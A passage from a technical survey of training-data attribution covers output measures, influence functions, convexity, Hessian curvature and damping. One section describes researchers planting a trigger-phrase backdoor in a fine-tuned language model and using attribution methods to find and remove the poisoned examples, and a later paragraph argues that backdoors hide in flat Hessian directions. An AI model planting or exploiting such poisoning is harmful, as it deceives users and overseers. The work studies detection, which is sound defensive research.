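This curvature is one reason attribution research came to use the soft margin. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) fitted linear models that predict a network's output from the list of examples in its training set. They could not use correctness as the output, because the networks they trained either all classified an image correctly or all misclassified it for more than 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images. They chose the hard margin after training 200 networks on the same data, because it was the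 only candidate whose values looked normally distributed, which suits a least-squares fit. For TRAK, Park and colleagues switched to the soft margin because the identity above turns a loss over many classes into the loss of a two-class logistic regression, for which statisticians already had a good leave-one-out formula. They also argued that the loss is too nonlinear in the margin for a linear approximation.

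That argument is weaker for rankings. The linear datamodeling score compares ranks for one test input at a time, so it is the same for the loss and the sign-flipped soft margin when a first-order attribution is computed from one model and tested on single retrained models. The loss can also work well when the changes are small. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) predicted test losses after removing random 1% subsets of the data, and their predictions were close in both size and rank. Practice remains mixed. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) uses the sign-flipped soft margin for most classifiers but the training loss for GPT-2.

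### A different question or a poor approximation

Li and colleagues argue that when two attribution methods rank the same training examples differently, they are often estimating different quantities, although researchers usually blame approximation error. They call this specification mismatch, and it arises when methods differ in output measure, intervention or training process. Two methods that differ in any of these choices could disagree even if both are exact, as in the table of P, Q and R. Approximation error is the gap between an estimate and the exact value of the quantity being estimated, and at least one method must have it if the two share all three choices and still disagree.

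To separate the two problems, they reused the FashionMNIST set-up from their runner-up experiment, a regularised logistic regression trained on 20,000 images. Its loss has a single minimum, so they could compute the effects of interventions accurately. They varied one choice at a time and compared rankings of 1,000 training examples using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They then repeated the comparisons on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network, whose loss is not convex.

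| Choice varied | Comparison | τ, FashionMNIST | τ, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output measure | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Output measure | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Output measure | Loss and logit | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Intervention | Removal and added weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| Intervention | Removal and added weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| Training process | One gradient step and five | 0.957 | 0.970 |
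| Training process | One gradient step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 0.058 |

To compare output measures, Li and colleagues took one real gradient step on each training example and recorded the exact change in each measure. On FashionMNIST, the loss and the logit ranked about 70% of pairs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected from unrelated rankings. The two rankings agreed more at the top, sharing 79% of their top 5% of examples. But the signs matched for only 57% of examples, so the choice between loss and logit matters more for deciding whether an example helps or harms than for finding the most influential examples.

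On FashionMNIST, rankings agreed least when the training process differed. A single gradient step and the inverse-Hessian response of an influence function ranked the training examples in almost unrelated orders. Gradient similarity and influence functions are therefore likely to disagree even when both are computed correctly.

Li and colleagues report the same qualitative patterns on CIFAR-10, but agreement between removal and added weight, which was high on FashionMNIST, was near zero for the network on CIFAR-10. The signs matched for only 5% of examples at the smaller weight and 11% at the larger one, far below chance. Incomplete training could explain this. If the network had not reached a minimum, re-optimising it would move the output in much the same direction whatever the intervention. Flipping the sign of the removal effects to compare them with those of added weight would then make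 nearly all the signs disagree. The CIFAR-10 intervention results are therefore weak evidence that removal and reweighting inherently differ.

The experiments also measured approximation error with all three choices fixed. The inverse-Hessian ranking agreed less with the ranking from re-optimisation as the added weight grew. Better numerical methods can reduce this error, but a more accurate Hessian will not turn an attribution of the logit into an attribution of the loss. An exact answer about one gradient step may mislead a user who needs the effect of removing training data as much as a bad estimate would.

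### Finding wrong labels

Li and colleagues next tested whether the output measure matters for a practical task. They mislabelled 20% of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images, trained a ResNet-18 (a standard image network) on all 45,000, and kept 5,000 correctly labelled images as a trusted set. Each method ranked the training images by their estimated harm to the model's outputs on the trusted set. The goal was to rank the mislabelled images first.

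The experiment compared three methods. GradSim takes dot products of gradients at the final model. TracIn adds up these products, weighted by the learning rate, over models saved during training. LiSSA approximates multiplication by the inverse Hessian through repeated small steps, so it estimates an influence function. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.2 for a random one.

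| Method | Loss | Logit | Hard margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSim | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
| LiSSA | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

Replacing the loss with the logit made TracIn the best method in the table and made LiSSA considerably worse. The loss gives little weight to trusted images that the model already classifies confidently, and in TracIn this weighting changes from one saved model to the next. The logit has no such weighting, which may partly explain why TracIn does better with it, but not why LiSSA does better with the loss.

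The best measure also depends on how far down the list one reads. In the top 1%, or about 450 images, the logit did at least as well as the other measures with all three methods, and between 97% and 99.5% of those images were mislabeled. In the top 10%, the logit was the worst choice for GradSim and LiSSA. Someone checking a few hundred images by hand might therefore choose a different measure from someone deleting thousands automatically.

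TracIn did best with the logit at all five rates of label noise tested, from 5% to 40%, and in all four network designs. The best choice for LiSSA varied with the noise rate and the network. In the ResNet-18, LiSSA did best with the loss when 5% or 10% of labels were wrong, and with the hard margin at higher rates. At 20% noise, however, the loss was better in two of the other three networks.

Removing the top 10% and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points for TracIn with the logit and by 1.1 points with the loss. For LiSSA, it raised accuracy by 2.2 points with the hard margin and by 1.4 with the loss. The smaller differences may be noise, because each figure averages only three retrained models. Removing a random 1% of images lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, while removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.7, which is hard to explain except by variation between runs.

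### Attributing a language model's answers

A language model's response contains many tokens (words or pieces of words), and the behaviour of interest may depend on only one of them. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, on 5,000 school science questions from ScienceQA. They replaced the answer with a wrong one in 500 of the training responses, and the explanation with one from a different question in another 500.

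The comparison covered four output measures: the loss over the whole response, the loss over the explanation only, the logit of the answer token, and the margin between that logit and the logit of the strongest competing answer. GradSim, TracIn, TRAK and LESS, a gradient method for selecting fine-tuning data, each ranked the training examples. For wrong answers, the answer's logit and margin gave areas of 0.64 to 0.94, while the explanation loss gave 0.11 to 0.13, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. For wrong explanations, the explanation loss did better than the answer measures. GradSim, for example, reached 0.596 with the explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer margin. The loss over the whole response worked poorly for finding wrong answers, probably because it averages the one answer token with all the tokens of the explanation.

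A second experiment planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a particular phrase appears. In 500 poisoned examples, a trigger phrase together with a certain context marker led to a wrong answer. Another 500 examples contained the trigger in a harmless context and kept the right answer. After fine-tuning, the model gave the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of test questions that met both conditions. Li and colleagues then removed the 500 highest-ranked examples and retrained. With TracIn, the results were:

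| Output measure | Area under precision-recall curve | Share of poisoned examples removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer logit | 0.872 | 84% | 5.3% |
| Answer margin | 0.782 | 75% | 5.1% |
| Response loss | 0.481 | 50% | 56% |
| Explanation loss | 0.104 | 11% | 80% |

Removing all 500 poisoned examples reduced attack success to 5.0%, so TracIn with either answer-based measure did almost as well as a perfect list. Accuracy on clean questions hardly changed. Removal based on the margin missed a quarter of the poisoned examples, but these were too few to restore the backdoor.

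Even with the answer logit, GradSim, TRAK and LESS each found only about a fifth of the poisoned examples, and attack success stayed near 80%. The results also depended on the test question and answer. TracIn's area fell from 0.872 to 0.308 when it attributed the logit of the wrong answer on questions without the trigger, and was 0.061 when it attributed the correct answer on questions with the trigger.

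TracIn also scored higher with the answer logit than with the response loss in two other language models: 0.855 versus 0.246 in Gemma-2-9B-it, and 0.464 versus 0.115 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But in the Llama model, a simple comparison of internal representations, which uses no output measure, averaged 0.626, though its results varied widely between training runs.

Sindlinger and colleagues found a similar dependence on the task when they traced the grammar of smaller language models to training sentences. They ranked the training sentences both by influence on a grammatical sentence alone and by the difference between influence on that sentence and on an ungrammatical counterpart. The two rankings were fairly similar for questions such as "Which girls ran?" and for facts about the world. Using the difference was essential for reflexives such as "himself" and for words such as "anymore" that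 normally need a negation. Subtracting the influence on the ungrammatical sentence removes much of the influence that comes from the words the two sentences share.

### Choosing an output measure

The choice of measure should depend on the alternative to the observed label. To explain why a classifier chose A over B, one can attribute $s_A - s_B$, which is as smooth as the scores and changes sign when B overtakes A. If any other class would count as a different outcome, the soft margin covers all of them without a kink. For a language model, the measure should include the tokens that express the behaviour, and the prompt should include whatever triggers it. For behaviours that cannot be reduced to one answer, *Concept Influence* attributes a direction in the network's internal activations.

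TracIn did best with the logit in both the label-noise and the backdoor tests, even though this reasoning would rule out the logit because it ignores the other classes. Those tests mostly measure how well corrupted examples are found, and a measure can do well at that without accurately predicting how removing each example would affect the label. For instance, a poisoned example directly raises the logit of the wrong class, so the logit can reveal it even if other examples affect the margin more.

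Li and colleagues therefore recommend trying several measures with the chosen method and, where possible, removing the selected examples and retraining. They could identify the best measure in their comparisons because they had planted the corruption themselves. A user with real data doesn't know which examples are corrupted, but could plant a few known errors as a trial. These errors would have to resemble the suspected ones, because a trial with wrong answers would favour the answer logit, which is a poor choice for finding wrong explanations.

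## Losses with more than one minimum, or none

If the output measure $f$ is smooth, the factor $\nabla f$ in the influence formula exists, but the formula also needs a single set of trained parameters $\theta(\varepsilon)$ for each weight $\varepsilon$. This requirement is not met when the loss has several minima or none. Many derivations exclude both cases by assuming that the loss is convex, a term that can mean three different things.

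A convex loss never rises above the chord between any two points on its graph, though it may touch the chord. A strictly convex loss stays below the chord everywhere between the two points, so it has at most one minimum. If it had two, the loss halfway between them would be lower than at either. A strongly convex loss has curvature of at least some fixed positive amount in every direction at every point. Of the three, only strong convexity guarantees that a minimum exists.

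| Loss | Example | Minima |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | $\theta^2$ | Exactly one |
| Strictly convex | $e^{-\theta}$ | One or none |
| Convex | $\max(0, \lvert\theta\rvert - 1)$ | None, one, or a connected set at the same height |
| Non-convex | $(\theta^2 - 1)^2$ | Any number, possibly at different heights |

### A loss with two wells

The last example in the table, $L(\theta) = (\theta^2 - 1)^2$, has minima at $-1$ and $1$, where the loss is zero, and a hilltop between them at 0. Its second derivative, $12\theta^2 - 4$, equals 8 at both minima. Now add a small term $\varepsilon\theta$, whose gradient is 1 everywhere. The influence formula gives $-1/8$ in both wells, so each minimum should move by about $-\varepsilon/8$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this is very accurate:

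| Well | Predicted minimum | Actual minimum | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1.0125 | −1.0123 | −0.1006 |
| Right | 0.9875 | 0.9873 | 0.0994 |

But the added term also breaks the tie between the wells. The left well is lower for any positive $\varepsilon$, and the right well is lower for any negative $\varepsilon$, so the global minimum jumps by about 2 as $\varepsilon$ changes sign. The influence function does not capture this jump, and a more accurate Hessian would not help, because the Hessian describes only the well where it is computed.

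The lowest value of the loss is close to $-|\varepsilon|$ for small $\varepsilon$, so it is continuous but has a kink at zero. The lowest loss is continuous in general because, for any fixed $\theta$, the perturbed loss $R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta)$ is a straight line in $\varepsilon$, and the minimum over a family of straight lines is a concave function, which is continuous as long as it stays finite. If the loss on each example is never negative, the lowest training loss changes continuously all the way to removal of the example, even if the parameters that achieve it do not. Two models with almost the same training loss may therefore have very different parameters.

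### Following one stationary point

A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero, which can be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) proved, without assuming convexity, that the influence formula correctly describes how such a point moves.

Their Theorem 1 starts from any point $\theta_0$ where the Hessian $H$ is invertible, and assumes that the gradient of the perturbed loss $R_\varepsilon$ is continuously differentiable. Then for every small enough $\varepsilon$, exactly one point $\Theta(\varepsilon)$ near $\theta_0$ satisfies

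$$\nabla R_\varepsilon(\Theta(\varepsilon)) = \nabla R(\theta_0).$$

This point starts at $\Theta(0) = \theta_0$ and moves smoothly, initially at the rate given by the influence formula. The proof applies the implicit function theorem to the equation above. The point $\theta_0$ need not be stationary. If the gradient there is nonzero, the path consists of the nearby points where the gradient keeps that same value.

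Corollary 1 covers the usual case, in which $\theta_0$ is a stationary point of the original loss. $\Theta(\varepsilon)$ is then a stationary point of the perturbed loss. If $\theta_0$ is also a local minimum, $\Theta(\varepsilon)$ is a local minimum of the perturbed loss for small $\varepsilon$, because the curvature changes continuously and so stays positive. These results don't depend on the loss far from $\theta_0$.

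The theorem gives no bound on how small $\varepsilon$ must be. In the double well, the right-hand minimum exists until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 1.54. At that value it merges with the local maximum at $\theta \approx 0.58$, and the second derivative there falls to zero. The influence-function estimate of the minimum's position at the same $\varepsilon$ is $\theta \approx 0.81$.

Influence functions therefore need an invertible Hessian at the trained model, but they don't need a convex loss. The Hessian can be invertible there even when the loss is non-convex, and convexity alone doesn't guarantee that it is. Strict convexity ensures that the loss has no other minimum, so any training procedure that reaches a minimum reaches the same one.

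### Which minimum retraining reaches

Schioppa and colleagues stress that retraining from scratch may not end at $\Theta(\varepsilon)$, because the formula ignores the path that training takes. For example, suppose training on the double well follows the gradient downhill in very small steps from $\theta = 0.01$. On the original loss, it ends at 1. Adding $0.1\,\theta$ to the loss moves the hilltop from 0 to 0.025, so the same starting point is now on the left slope and training ends at $-1.012$. The influence function predicts a change of $-0.0125$, but the actual change is about $-2.01$.

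The prediction is good from most starting points. If both runs start at the same point, drawn uniformly at random between $-1$ and $1$, only about one pair of runs in 80 ends in different wells. But the jumps between wells are so large that these few pairs account for two-thirds of the change in the average of $\theta$.

The formula also applies at the hilltop, where it correctly predicts a movement of $\varepsilon/4$. But training would leave the hilltop after the slightest push, so we learn little about training from this prediction. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that, for the same reason, the derivative of the trained parameters with respect to an example's weight should diverge when training converges to a saddle.

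Bae and colleagues distinguish a warm start, which retrains from the already trained parameters, from a cold start, which retrains from a fresh initialisation. Influence functions fit the warm start more naturally because they describe the loss only near the trained model. The difference between the two results, which Bae and colleagues call the warm-start gap, disappears if the loss after removal is strongly convex.

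Influence functions can wrongly predict the effect of removing an example even when the total loss is strongly convex before the removal. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and two training examples with losses $\tfrac12(a+b-2)^2$ and $\tfrac12(a-2)^2$. The total loss is strongly convex, with its minimum at $a = 2$, $b = 0$, where both losses are zero. The gradient of the second loss is also zero there, so the influence function predicts that removing the second example changes nothing. This is correct if retraining starts from that minimum (a warm start). But the remaining loss, though still convex, is zero along the whole line $a + b = 2$. If retraining starts from $a = b = 0$ (a cold start), gradient descent ends at $a = b = 1$, which halves $a$. Bae and colleagues explain that, with a quadratic loss, gradient descent generally converges to the minimum closest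 to its starting point.

Some jumps between minima do no harm. The double well is also the squared error of a model that predicts $\theta^2$ when the target is 1, so both wells give the same prediction. Suppose a second training example has target 2, which adds $\varepsilon(\theta^2 - 2)^2$ to the loss. Its influence on $\theta$ is $\tfrac12$ in the right well and $-\tfrac12$ in the left, but its influence on the prediction is 1 in both. Neural networks have many such equivalent minima, since swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves every output unchanged. Because of these symmetries, Fisher, Liu and colleagues compared influences on test loss, not on parameters, in the language-model experiments of *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*. The harm from having several minima depends on how much the chosen output differs between them.

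### Separable data and weights that never settle

Without regularisation, the logistic regression loss may have no minimum. This happens when the data are linearly separable, meaning that some weight vector $w$ classifies every training example correctly. With inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i = \pm 1$, this condition is $y_i w^\top x_i > 0$ for all $i$. Scaling up such a $w$ pushes every loss term $\log(1 + e^{-y_i w^\top x_i})$ towards zero, so the total loss approaches zero but never reaches it.

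*Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) credits Albert and Anderson (1984) with showing that a finite estimate exists only when the data are not separable. In *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression*, Freund, Grigas and Mazumder (2018) measure a data set's distance from separability as the average amount by which the best weight vector of length 1 misclassifies the data. If this number is positive, the loss has a unique minimum with an invertible Hessian, and the minimising weight vector has length at most the lowest loss divided by it. The minimum can therefore be very far from zero when the data are nearly separable.

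Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what training does when there is no minimum. At any finite $w$, a small step along a separating vector lowers the loss on every example, so the gradient is never zero. Gradient descent gives

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t),$$

where $t$ counts the steps and $\hat w$ points along the separator that leaves the widest margin between the classes. The remainder $\rho(t)$ grows far more slowly than $\log t$. The weights grow forever, but their direction settles, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the limiting direction as the meaningful result of training.

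The influence formula still returns a number in this situation. For example, a model with a single weight $\theta$ might be trained on two examples with label $+1$, at $x = 1$ and $x = 2$. The weight starts at zero and follows the gradient of the average loss continuously for a time $t$. The table shows what happens without the example at $x = 1$.

| Training time | θ with both | θ without x = 1 | Actual change | Predicted change |
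|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.00 | 2.64 | −1.36 | −0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.52 | 4.95 | −3.57 | −1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.12 | 7.25 | −5.87 | −1.00 |

The prediction settles at $-1$ while the actual change grows without limit. The example at $x = 1$ is closest to the boundary and makes $\theta$ grow like $\log t$. Without it, $\theta$ grows only like $\tfrac12 \log t$. The formula is still accurate for a tiny change in weight. Reducing the weight of $x = 1$ by 1% lowers $\theta$ by about 0.01, as predicted. The formula fails for full removal because removing the example changes the rate of growth, which no small reduction in weight does.

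Removing an example can also leave the loss with no minimum. Suppose ten examples all have $x = 1$, nine with label $+1$ and one with label $-1$. The minimum is at $\theta = \log 9 \approx 2.20$, where the model gives the positive label a probability of 0.9. The influence function predicts that removing the negative example will raise $\theta$ by 1, but the remaining data are separable, so $\theta$ grows without limit during retraining. The error is therefore infinite if the output is the logit, which in this model is $\theta$ itself. If the output is the probability, the error is only 0.01, because the formula predicts a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 and retraining approaches 1.

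Separable data are common when a model has many features. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) describes a sharp boundary between cases where the loss has a minimum and cases where it doesn't. When the numbers of examples and features are both large, whether a minimum exists depends only on the ratio of features to examples and on how strongly the features predict the label. Soudry and colleagues point out that the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for neural network classifiers, also has no minimum on separable data.

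The loss can also have a minimum in some directions but not in others. *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (2018) splits any data set into a largest separable part and a remainder on which the loss is strongly convex. Gradient descent converges in the directions that the remainder determines and diverges along the maximum-margin direction of the separable part. Training examples could still have a well-defined influence on an output that depends only on the directions in which gradient descent converges.

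### Conditions that hold only near the solution

Adding a regulariser $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ makes logistic regression strongly convex, with curvature of at least $\lambda$ everywhere. This restores the minimum but gives only a weak guarantee of accuracy. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) observe that practical values of $\lambda$ are small, while earlier error bounds grow like $1/\lambda^3$. The value of $\lambda$ that gives the best test loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. With that choice and a fixed number of features, the earlier bounds get worse as the training set grows, although the real errors get smaller.

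The trouble is that these bounds use the lowest curvature found anywhere, and the curvature of the logistic loss decays exponentially for large weights. What matters is the curvature between the old solution and the new one. Fisher and colleagues therefore use a condition called pseudo self-concordance, which limits how fast the curvature can change. For a loss with one parameter it requires

$$|\ell'''(\theta)| \le R\, \ell''(\theta)$$

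for some constant $R$. The relative change in curvature is then at most $R$ per unit of distance. Over a distance $s$ the curvature can grow or shrink by at most a factor of $e^{Rs}$, so it stays within a factor of 2 up to a distance of about $0.69/R$. With many parameters, the same limit applies to the curvature in every direction. Squared error meets the condition for any $R$, because its third derivative is zero. The logistic loss meets it with $R$ equal to the length of the longest input vector.

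The condition does not guarantee a minimum, since the logistic loss satisfies it on separable data too. Fisher and colleagues assume separately that the minimum is unique and that the Hessian for the whole population is invertible there. Under further conditions on the spread of the gradients and Hessians, they prove that the squared difference between the influence computed from $n$ examples and its value for the whole population is, with high probability, at most a constant times

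$$\frac{R^2 p_\star^2}{\mu_\star n}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $\mu_\star$ is the smallest curvature of the population loss at its minimum, and $p_\star$ is an effective number of parameters, which can be much smaller than the real number.

In simulations with nine parameters, the squared error fell at the predicted rate of $1/n$. On two real data sets, about health insurance and cash payments, the rate sometimes differed, but the error stayed below the bound. The theorem covers sampling error but not the gap between influence and removal, so an influence estimate from a large sample can be precise and still predict the results of retraining poorly.

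Rubinstein and Hopkins address removal directly by studying the Newton step, a relative of the influence function that uses the Hessian of the remaining data instead of the full data. Let $\theta_N$ be the point this step reaches. They use the change in the Hessian along the step to bound the size of the remaining loss's gradient at $\theta_N$ by $h$. Suppose also that the curvature is at least $c$ within a distance $r$ of $\theta_N$, and that $h/c < r$. In any direction away from $\theta_N$, the slope starts no lower than $-h$ and rises at a rate of at least $c$, so the loss increases between distances $h/c$ and $r$. The remaining loss therefore has a local minimum within $h/c$ of $\theta_N$.

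All these quantities describe the loss near points that one can compute without retraining. Earlier local conditions required good curvature around the retrained parameters, or on the way to them, so one had to know roughly where those parameters were to check the conditions. If the remaining loss is convex everywhere, the local minimum is also the global one, and the theorem bounds the distance from $\theta_N$ to the fully retrained model. In the example with ten data points, the conditions must fail because the loss has no minimum after the removal. For a non-convex loss, Rubinstein and Hopkins note that the theorem shows only that a nearby minimum exists, not that any particular training algorithm will find it.

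## Flat directions, negative curvature and damping

The influence formula works for a non-convex loss as long as the Hessian $H$ at the trained model is invertible. But in neural networks, the loss is almost flat in most directions and may curve downwards in others.

The eigenvectors of $H$ are perpendicular directions $v_1, \dots, v_p$ in parameter space, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the loss along $v_i$. Splitting both gradients along these directions turns the influence into a sum:

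$$I_f(z) = -\sum_{i=1}^{p} \frac{(v_i^\top \nabla f)\,(v_i^\top \nabla L)}{\lambda_i}.$$

Inverting the Hessian divides each term by its curvature. If both gradients have a component of 1 along $v_i$, the term is $-0.5$ for a curvature of 2, $-1{,}000$ for 0.001 and $+1{,}000$ for $-0.001$. A tiny error in a small curvature can therefore move a training example from one end of a ranking to the other.

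### Why networks have flat and negative directions

The Hessian of a trained network usually has a few large eigenvalues and many near zero. In a ResNet-50 image network, *Hessian Surgery* (2026) found eight leading eigenvalues between 20.5 and 828.6, while the near-zero eigenvalues had a median of 0.0134. Because influence functions use the inverse Hessian, a direction with that median curvature would contribute about 62,000 times as much to the influence estimate as the sharpest direction if their gradient components were equal. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) changes a network's weights along such flat directions while approximately preserving its outputs.

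To see where the eigenvalues come from, write $y_i(\theta)$ for the network's outputs on training example $i$, $J_i$ for the matrix of their first derivatives, and $\ell_i(y)$ for the loss as a function of the outputs. Differentiating twice gives

$$\nabla^2 L(z_i, \theta) = J_i^\top\, \nabla^2 \ell_i\, J_i + \sum_a \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial y_a}\, \nabla^2 y_{i,a}(\theta).$$

The average of the first term over the training set is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, $G$. It has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are. The second term contains the curvature of the network itself and can have eigenvalues of either sign.

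Part of the flatness comes from having more parameters than data. In a network with one output, each training example adds at most one curved direction to $G$, so with a million parameters and 50,000 examples, $G$ is exactly flat in at least 950,000 directions. But Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, points out that the cluster of near-zero eigenvalues persists even with far more examples than parameters. He traces it to a nearby, highly symmetric configuration of the network, where symmetry forces many eigenvalues to be zero or equal. Moving back to the real network breaks the symmetry and separates a few large eigenvalues from the rest. He analyzes three-layer ReLU networks in detail and briefly sketches the analysis for other designs.

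Negative eigenvalues come from the second term. In the double well $(\theta^2 - 1)^2$, with model output $\theta^2$, the Gauss-Newton term at $\theta = \tfrac12$ is 2 and the second term is $-3$, so the curvature is $-1$. At the minimum $\theta = 1$, the model fits perfectly and the second term vanishes. No minimum can have a negative eigenvalue, so finding one means training did not stop at a minimum. Schioppa and colleagues found a smallest eigenvalue of about $-5$ in their ResNet experiments, and their regularisation, on the order of $10^{-4}$, was far too weak to cancel it.

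Some negative estimates are only noise. *Hessian Surgery* also obtained a value of $-1.1$ for its ResNet-50 and attributes it to the random sampling in its estimation method. Rounding adds more error. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the spectra of language models with up to 100 billion parameters. They put the typical error in multiplying the Hessian by a vector at about $10^{-5}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-2}$ in bfloat16. The bfloat16 error is about as large as the median curvature in the ResNet-50, so low precision can hide even the sign of a small eigenvalue.

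### A line of minima

The loss $L = \tfrac12(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 1)^2$ has a minimum at every point on the line $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 1$. Its Hessian $H$ has eigenvalue 2 along $(1, 1)$ and 0 along $(1, -1)$, so $H$ has no inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H + \lambda I$ for a small positive $\lambda$.

Suppose the trained model is at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and we add a new example with loss $\tfrac12(\theta_1 + \tfrac12)^2$ and weight $\varepsilon$. Its gradient is $(1, 0)$, which is half of $(1, 1)$ plus half of $(1, -1)$. The damped inverse divides the first part by $2 + \lambda$ and the second by $\lambda$:

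$$(H + \lambda I)^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{2(2+\lambda)} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2\lambda} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Damping λ | Influence on θ₁ + θ₂ | Influence on θ₁ − θ₂ | Predicted change in θ₁ for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.498 | −100 | −0.50 |
| 0.001 | −0.500 | −1,000 | −5.0 |

Dividing $\lambda$ by ten multiplies the flat component by ten and barely changes the curved component. The influence score is therefore reliable for an output that depends only on $\theta_1 + \theta_2$, but the choice of damping determines its size for an output that depends only on $\theta_1 - \theta_2$.

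The derivative does not exist here, so no value of $\lambda$ gives the right one. For any positive weight, however small, the new minimum is at $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac32)$, where both losses are zero, so $\theta_1$ falls by 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the larger damping predicts half of this change and the smaller damping predicts five times as much.

### Repairs and what they assume

The table shows the factor by which several repairs multiply a gradient component, depending on the curvature in its direction.

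| Method | Curvature 2 | Curvature 0.001 | Curvature 0 | Curvature −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inverse | 0.5 | 1,000 | undefined | −0.2 |
| Damping, λ = 0.01 | 0.498 | 91 | 100 | −0.2 |
| Damping, λ = 6 | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 1 |
| Pseudoinverse | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Leading eigenvectors only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

Damping assumes that the parameters stay close to their trained values. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) describes damping as a trust region, a neighbourhood in which the quadratic approximation of the loss is more accurate. For the approximation to have a minimum, $\lambda$ must be larger than the size of the most negative eigenvalue. In the ResNet of Schioppa and colleagues, that means $\lambda > 5$. Damping this strong shrinks the effect of moderately curved directions and, as the table shows, gives the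 most weight to the direction that curved downwards. Weaker damping can make the problem worse. For example, $\lambda = 0.01$ turns a curvature of $-0.0099$ into 0.0001, which multiplies that component by 10,000.

Damping values in the literature differ widely. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) uses $10^{-8}$ as the default for one of its Hessian approximations. It also warns that the TRAK software adds damping to the Hessian of the summed loss instead of the average loss, so equivalent values differ by a factor equal to the number of training examples. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) notes that the quality of the scores also depends on the damping when researchers compress gradients by random projection to save memory.

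Replacing $H$ with the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$ removes the negative eigenvalues without heavy damping. In the double well at $\theta = \tfrac12$, it changes the curvature from $-1$ to 2, which corrects the sign of the influence. The replacement treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters near the trained model, which is accurate when the training errors are small or the outputs curve little. $G$ can still be singular, so Zhu and Cangelosi recommend adding damping to it. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* also uses $G$ throughout.

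For squared error and cross-entropy, the danger for training examples comes from nearly flat directions of $G$ rather than exactly flat ones. Moving along an exactly flat direction leaves every training loss unchanged to first order, so a training example's gradient has no component there to inflate. The new example in the line of minima did have such a component, because its loss was not part of the Hessian.

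The pseudoinverse inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and ignores directions with an eigenvalue of exactly zero. Schioppa and colleagues justify this by holding the parameters fixed along the flat directions and applying their theorem to the rest. This is correct if retraining moves the model only in curved directions. For the line of minima, the pseudoinverse gives zero influence on $\theta_1 - \theta_2$, but the true change is $-2$. The pseudoinverse also requires an exact distinction between zero and nonzero eigenvalues, which numerical estimates cannot provide. Inverting an eigenvalue of $10^{-8}$ multiplies a component by 100 million, while an eigenvalue of exactly zero is ignored.

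Schioppa and colleagues therefore suggest keeping only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, which Arnoldi iteration can approximate. This removes the nearly flat directions but can keep one with a strongly negative eigenvalue, which reverses the sign of that direction's contribution. It also assumes that the discarded directions don't matter. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) cites one argument in favour, that gradients concentrate in the directions of the largest eigenvalues.

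Discarding the flat directions could, however, hide the poisoned examples that an investigator wants to find. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that a hidden backdoor must rely mainly on flat directions, because using sharp ones would damage the model's ordinary behaviour. They confirmed this in a toy model, but it may not hold more widely.

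### The question that damped influence functions answer

Bae and colleagues asked what a damped influence function computes if it does not predict the result of retraining. Damping is equivalent to adding the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \hat\theta\|^2$ to the training loss, which keeps the new parameters near the old ones. The damped formula estimates, to first order, how the minimum of this penalised loss moves.

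A further change deals with models that have not finished training. If such a model continues training without one example, most of its movement reflects the extra training, not the removal. Bae and colleagues replace the training loss with one for which the current parameters $\theta_s$ are already optimal. It uses the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new outputs $y$ are from the current outputs $y^s$:

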